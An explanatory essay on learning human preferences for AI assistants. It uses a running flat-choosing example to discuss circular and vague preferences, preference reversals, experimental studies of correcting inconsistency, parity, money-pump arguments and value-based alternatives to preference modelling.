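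A fair objection is that this makes the choice arbitrary. Nadia's decision about which adviser to trust could depend on her mood or on what she read last, just as the simulations did. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how a choice can create a standard without being arbitrary. He points out only that people aren't indifferent about such choices, whereas they would be indifferent between two identical tins of soup.

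So if Nadia decides for herself, her answer still depends on the path she takes to it, but she can take that path into account. The assistant can tell her that she would probably favour whichever cause she read about first, and show her the best arguments for both side by side. She might then distrust her first reaction, ask a friend to argue the other side, or decide that she cares too much about both causes to give everything to one. The assistant shouldn't give her one of the books first without telling her that the order could affect her choice, because it could then settle that choice without her knowing.

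## Circular, constructed and vague preferences: where weighting fails

Whichever book Nadia read first, she ended up with a consistent ranking of the two causes, but people's preferences don't always form a ranking. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) illustrates this with a choice of flats, adapted here for Nadia. She is choosing between three flats at the same rent, and she cares about size, commuting time and closeness to nature.

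| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Long | Fairly near |
| B | Medium | Short | Far |
| C | Small | Medium | Close |

Nadia compares flats two at a time on size, commute and nearness to nature, and prefers whichever is better on more of the three. She prefers A to B because it is larger and nearer to nature. She prefers B to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. But she prefers C to A because it has a shorter commute and is nearer to nature. These preferences run in a circle, so whichever flat the assistant rents for her, she would prefer another.

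### Fitting scores to a circle

Suppose Nadia prefers A to B with a strength of 3, B to C with a strength of 2, and C to A with a strength of 2. A learner could fit scores to these comparisons by least squares, matching gaps to strengths as in Armstrong's later method. But the gaps between any three scores cancel out round the circle:

(A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0

Nadia's stated strengths add up to 7. The squared errors are smallest when the learner spreads this excess equally, taking 7/3 off each strength.

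| Comparison | Stated strength | Fitted gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| B over C | 2 | −1/3 | 7/3 |
| C over A | 2 | −1/3 | 7/3 |

A negative gap means that the learner has reversed the preference. The scores put A above C by 1/3 and C above B by 1/3, although Nadia prefers C to A and B to C. This ranking contradicts two of her three statements, whereas the ranking A, B, C would contradict only one. Armstrong's extra weighting by strength changes the gaps to about 1.25, −0.63 and −0.63 but leaves the flats in the same order.

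If all three preferences had a strength of 2, every fitted gap would be 0. The learner would report that Nadia was indifferent, although she would pay to swap any of the flats for one of the others.

The differences in the last column can show that the learner's scores are unreliable. Each is 7/3, while the largest fitted gap is 2/3. When the same method ranked curry, soup and salad, the differences were 1/3 and the smallest gap was 2/3, so the ranking was much safer. The differences also distinguish a circle from real indifference. Both produce gaps of 0, but the differences would be 0 for someone who doesn't mind which flat she gets and 2 for a circle of equal strengths.

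Multiplying by confidence or stability doesn't remove the circle, because a positive weight never changes the direction of a preference. Weighting can still help if Nadia is much less sure of one comparison than of the others. If her doubts reduced the strength of C over A from 2 to 0.2, the fit would rank the flats A, B, C and contradict only the comparison she doubted. But if she is equally sure of all three, her confidence gives the learner no reason to contradict one rather than another.

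The learner could ask a different kind of question, such as how many extra minutes she would travel for a second bedroom. Counting advantages ignores their size, so thinking about size might make her preferences consistent, but she might also make up an answer on the spot.

### When the question creates the preference

In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets and also to put a price on each bet. In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a modest win and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the bet with the more likely win but put a higher price on the other.

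Suppose the bets are a 90% chance of £10 and a 10% chance of £90. Someone chooses the likelier win, but would sell it for £8 and wants £12 for the long shot. Their preferences form another circle, because they prefer the long shot to £10 in cash, £10 to the likelier win, and the likelier win to the long shot. A common explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when naming a price and on the chances of winning when choosing, though they learn nothing new about the bets from either question.

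Thoma notes that decision scientists often think people construct preferences on the spot, and cites later work by Lichtenstein and Slovic. But a reversal alone doesn't prove there was no earlier preference. People may really prefer the likelier win and be bad at pricing long shots. Either way, a learner that asked only for prices might collect consistent answers and never discover the problem. A learner should ask important questions in more than one form and, if the answers conflict, show the person the conflict.

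### Which contradictions people correct

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied how people respond when they see such conflicts. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of consistent choice and asked whether they wanted each rule to choose for them or preferred to choose for themselves. One rule forbids circular choices. Another says that if you choose one bet from three, you should still choose it when one of the others is removed. People accepted the rules about 85% of the time, but accepted deliberately silly opposites, such as a rule that requires circular choices, only about 10% of the time.

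The participants then made 33 choices between bets that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations. People broke a rule 30% of the time when they had accepted it and 24% of the time when they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the bets they had chosen. They could change the bets, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was, and any of these decisions could affect their pay.

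Across 468 conflicts, people changed their bets to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict in place 37% of the time. The rates varied widely between rules.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed bets to fit | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when asked again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore the loss of an option you didn't choose | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
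| Avoid circles | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a change in a prize that both bets share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep a preference when both bets are mixed with the same third bet | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Never take a bet with worse chances throughout | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Some people may have changed their bets just because a screen pointed out a conflict. The opposite rules help to test this, because people who had accepted one were also shown where their bets conflicted with it. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data with the rules separated and each person counted equally. People corrected their bets clearly more often to fit the sensible rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases, avoiding circular choices and ignoring the removal of an unchosen option. Choosing the same way again might be a third, but too few people had accepted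 the opposite rule for a useful comparison.

Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about unchosen options on 451 new participants online. Those who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. The effect therefore seems real, but the online participants left most of their violations uncorrected.

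Reflection thus seems best at removing contradictions that people can see at a glance. The rules that involve mixing bets are harder to follow, and people may not understand why their choices break them, or may disagree with the rules. Bayle and colleagues cite several studies in which people kept breaking the rule about mixing in a third bet even after hearing the arguments for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both existing ways of testing this involve some "education" or "preaching", so corrected choices may partly reflect what the experimenters taught.

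None of this shows that Nadia could resolve her circle. In two of the three tests for circles, one bet was clearly better in both its average prize and its risk of a poor result, so people whose choices formed a circle had probably made a mistake. Nadia's flats are closely matched, and she hasn't overlooked anything. She may well agree that her preferences shouldn't run in a circle, but that doesn't settle which one to give up. Flat A wins if she gives up her preference for C over A, flat B wins if she gives up A over B, and flat C wins if she gives up B over C.

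### Precise preferences and imprecise welfare

Thoma bases an argument on this gap. Many economists who study people's mistakes try to work out what someone would prefer if she were consistent, and treat this as a measure of her welfare. Thoma's objection would hold even if everyone ought to be consistent.

Thoma grants that rational people have complete preferences without circles, as standard decision theory requires. It doesn't follow that an economist can measure Nadia's welfare by assuming that she already has such preferences, an inference Thoma calls the precision fallacy. The theory requires her to settle on *some* consistent ranking. If neither the theory nor her present desires determine which, there may be no fact about which flat is better for her until she settles on one.

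Vague desires are one source of the problem. Imagine a long row of flats, the first clearly tacky and the last clearly tasteful, where each differs from its neighbour by something as small as a door handle. Someone who only wants a tasteful flat will be indifferent between any two neighbours but prefer the last flat to the first. To be consistent, she must prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere in the row, but her idea of good taste gives her no basis for choosing where.

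Attitudes to risk can leave room for choice too. In an updated version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, 100 tickets determine the prize.

| Choice | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, risky option | €250 million | €1.25 billion | Nothing |
| First, safe option | €250 million | €250 million | €250 million |
| Second, risky option | Nothing | €1.25 billion | Nothing |
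| Second, safer option | Nothing | €250 million | €250 million |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. This combination is inconsistent with standard theory for someone who cares only about the money. Within each choice, tickets 1 to 89 give the same prize whichever option you take, so they shouldn't matter, and the remaining tickets offer the same prizes in both choices. A person could become consistent by taking the risk both times or neither time. Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact about people determines which of these would better reflect their attitude to risk.

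An analyst who insists on a precise answer must then supply part of it. Thoma points out that advocates of nudges tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and that some methods for correcting choices about risk assume that people should be risk-neutral. Similarly, the least-squares fit puts flat A ahead by 1/3, but this margin comes from the analyst's decision to minimise squared errors rather than from Nadia's preferences.

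Thoma's conclusion assumes that welfare depends on what people want for themselves. If welfare consisted of pleasure, one flat might make Nadia happiest and be best for her however confused her preferences were. Thoma also doesn't show that every inconsistent person's desires leave open what is best for them, since some people have just made a mistake about one option. But where a person's desires do leave it open, observing them more accurately won't help. This is close to what Armstrong calls fuzziness.

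Thoma suggests either accepting an incomplete ranking, as Bernheim and Rangel's approach does, or filling the gaps using values such as health. The second option requires admitting that these values aren't the person's own and letting democratic institutions control the choice. For a personal assistant, the incomplete ranking seems better. If a fourth flat is larger than A, has a shorter commute than B and is closer to nature than C, the assistant can recommend it without settling how Nadia ranks the other three. If there is no such flat, it can lay out the trade-offs and let her choose.

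### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good, and calls such options *on a par*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on Chang's work and gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

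We can test whether the two options are equal by slightly improving one of them. If they were exactly equal, another £100 a year in the secure country would make moving the better choice. If the person is just as torn after hearing about the £100, the options probably weren't equal to begin with.

In some cases, one country may in fact be slightly better for her even though she can't tell which, and the learner would then have a reason to look for more information. But people can remain torn when they know both options well, and then one more fact is less likely to settle the matter.

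A learner that stores one number for each outcome can't represent this. If it gives both countries 50, the extra £100 raises the secure country to 50.1, and the learner recommends that she move. Storing a range for each country, such as 40 to 60, and treating overlapping ranges as unranked would avoid this error but cause another. The secure country with the £100 would have a range of 40.1 to 60.1, which overlaps with 40 to 60, so the learner would leave it unranked against the same country without the £100, even though it is plainly better.

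The learner can avoid both mistakes by keeping several complete rankings. Freedom comes first in some and security in others, but the extra £100 is an improvement in all of them. The learner prefers one option to another only when it is higher in every ranking. Hill used sets of rankings in a similar way to represent a lack of confidence, but here the person may be quite confident that neither country is better.

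*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also cites Chang for the idea that an act of will, such as deciding to pursue a particular career, can give someone a reason to act. If so, a person who commits to staying and fighting for her country's democracy gains a reason to stay that she didn't have before. An assistant can explain what her life would involve if she stayed or left, but it can't make that commitment for her.

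### Whether incoherence needs fixing

If circular preferences and gaps in preferences did people serious harm, a learner would have good reason to remove them, even somewhat arbitrarily. The best-known argument that they do is the money pump. Suppose Nadia rents flat A, and an estate agent charges £10 for each move. She prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, so she pays to move to C, then to B, then back to A. She is back where she started and £30 poorer.

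It isn't obvious why losing £30 should make her change her mind about the flats. By her own comparisons, each move was worth more than £10, so she can see the £30 as the price of three improvements.

We also can't settle this by taking all her preferences at face value. Suppose someone is always indifferent between an hour of free time and £10, and also between an hour and £20. They could sell an hour for £20 and buy it back for £10 without minding either exchange. They could gain any amount of money by repeating this, or lose any amount by repeating the reverse. Their preferences therefore imply that they don't care how much money they have, and someone indifferent to everything has no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

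Real people do care about losing money. Nadia would much rather have flat A and £30 than flat A alone. She is probably surer of this than of any comparison between the flats, and she would give the same answer to almost any version of the question. Her confidence in this preference and its stability give her a reason to stop paying for moves, but no way to rank the flats.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if they are complete, free of circles and satisfy two further conditions. It doesn't prove that an agent whose preferences break those conditions will lose anything. Proving that would require further assumptions about which offers the agent receives and how it responds. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that any sufficiently intelligent agent will maximise a utility function, although some writers on AI treat results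 like these as proof of that claim and cite this theorem most often. Defenders of the argument find the further assumptions reasonable, and expect capable agents to be coherent enough for the theory to describe them well.

The assumptions matter most when preferences have gaps. Suppose Nadia can't rank a flat near her office against one by the sea. She swaps the office flat for the sea flat, then swaps back for £50 more rent. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they leave her worse off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a simple defence, proposed by Elliott Thornley and developed formally by Sami Petersen, in which an agent never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. Nadia would then refuse the second swap, because she has already given up the same flat at a lower rent.

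The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has given the most extensive money-pump arguments, holds that a choice should depend only on what is still possible. On that view, the cheaper rent is irrelevant once Nadia has turned it down. But people remember what they have turned down, and it seems sensible for her to use that memory to avoid paying £50 for nothing.

The same rule also stops Nadia from going in circles. If she starts in A, she moves to C but refuses to go on to B, because B is worse than A, which she gave up. Likewise, she ends in A if she starts in B, and in B if she starts in C. She pays only once, though her final flat depends on where she began. An assistant could protect her even more simply by warning her that a series of moves is about to return her to a flat she has already left, and neither method requires a utility function.

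Making preferences fully coherent by closing every gap also takes a lot of thought, and closing gaps carelessly can create new circular preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that choosing consistently would take an impractical amount of computing for many utility functions.

In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, Armstrong argues that a learner can leave people's quirks in place without losing much. He compares a quirk to a government's one-off limit on the price of bread. Bakers respond with smaller loaves and more cake, which is slightly inefficient but not disastrous. Similarly, many people hate the idea of calculating whose life to save, yet health services make such calculations without individuals having to face them. Armstrong thinks a powerful AI could respect people's exaggerated fear of terrorism by putting on a good show of security, while taking very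 little effort away from preventing other causes of death. He would rather let a bias count as a preference than lose a real preference by mistaking it for a bias.

Armstrong calls this reasoning by weak analogy. A commenter pointed out the risk that an AI able to get round people's biases could get round their preferences too. Armstrong replied that the AI would still satisfy the preferences it got round. But a show of security satisfies only the wish to *feel* safe, and some people want to know how safe they really are. The argument works better for Nadia's flats. As the assistant's abilities grow, it becomes more likely to find a flat that beats all three, and then her circular preferences among them do no harm.

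### Starting from reasons

All the methods so far take a person's preferences as data and try to repair them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that this is the wrong place to start, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons. The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages. The person first *evaluates* each option by several standards, such as comfort and beauty. She then *commensurates* the standards, weighing them against each other as far as she can in that situation. Finally, she *decides*, using a ranking that may still be incomplete.

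On this model, a learner would record that Nadia judges flats by size, commute and nature, and that her preferences become circular when she combines the three judgements by counting. It wouldn't need to treat any of them as a mistake, and it could choose its next question from this record.

The paper accepts ordinary scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For an assistant that helps with a person's whole life, it proposes aiming instead for the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should agree on together. A good assistant would be open about what it doesn't know, and wouldn't pretend to know which option is better in a hard choice. It would put a person's values before her passing requests and refuse to harm others. It would still learn what each person prefers, but as information to use in helping them.

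*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences can reflect anything that affects a choice, including addiction, social pressure and fashion. Economists and philosophers try to correct for this with full information or meta-preferences, but the paper replies that someone must first decide what counts as full information or a distorted choice, and preferences don't determine that. Writing values down in ordinary language isn't enough either, because an AI told to be helpful must still work out whether giving a student the answers to a take-home exam would help her.

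Edelman and colleagues want *thick* models of value, which record what a value is about, why a person holds it and how it relates to their other values. In one version, Klingefjord and colleagues represent a value as what someone pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. In interviews, they asked people how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A record of preferences might show only whether each person wanted ChatGPT to recommend abortion, and a written statement might be a slogan such as "pro-life". The interviewers asked what people would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether they were kind or supportive. People on opposite sides of the political argument may have more in common in what they pay attention to.

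Nadia may want a large flat so that friends can stay, in which case a medium one with a sofa bed might do. A learner that knew only how strongly she prefers a large flat would have no reason to suggest this. When two values still conflict, Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a third value that explains when each should come first. For instance, respect for the other person may explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

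Such a value won't always exist. If Nadia wants both room for her friends and a short journey to work, her reasons don't determine how many extra minutes of travel a spare room is worth. An interview can also create the values it records, just as asking for a price can create a preference, so the learner would still need to ask again in different ways. Deciding what qualifies as a value also takes judgement. Edelman and colleagues would exclude acquiring wealth, for example, because it is only a means to other ends, but some people may want wealth for its own sake. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

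Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They drew the papers from those citing four influential works, three of which mention human preferences or feedback in their titles, so the sample may exaggerate how common this is. An assistant trained to use preferences as a substitute for values would have only Nadia's three comparisons to go on, and it couldn't work out from them which flat to choose.
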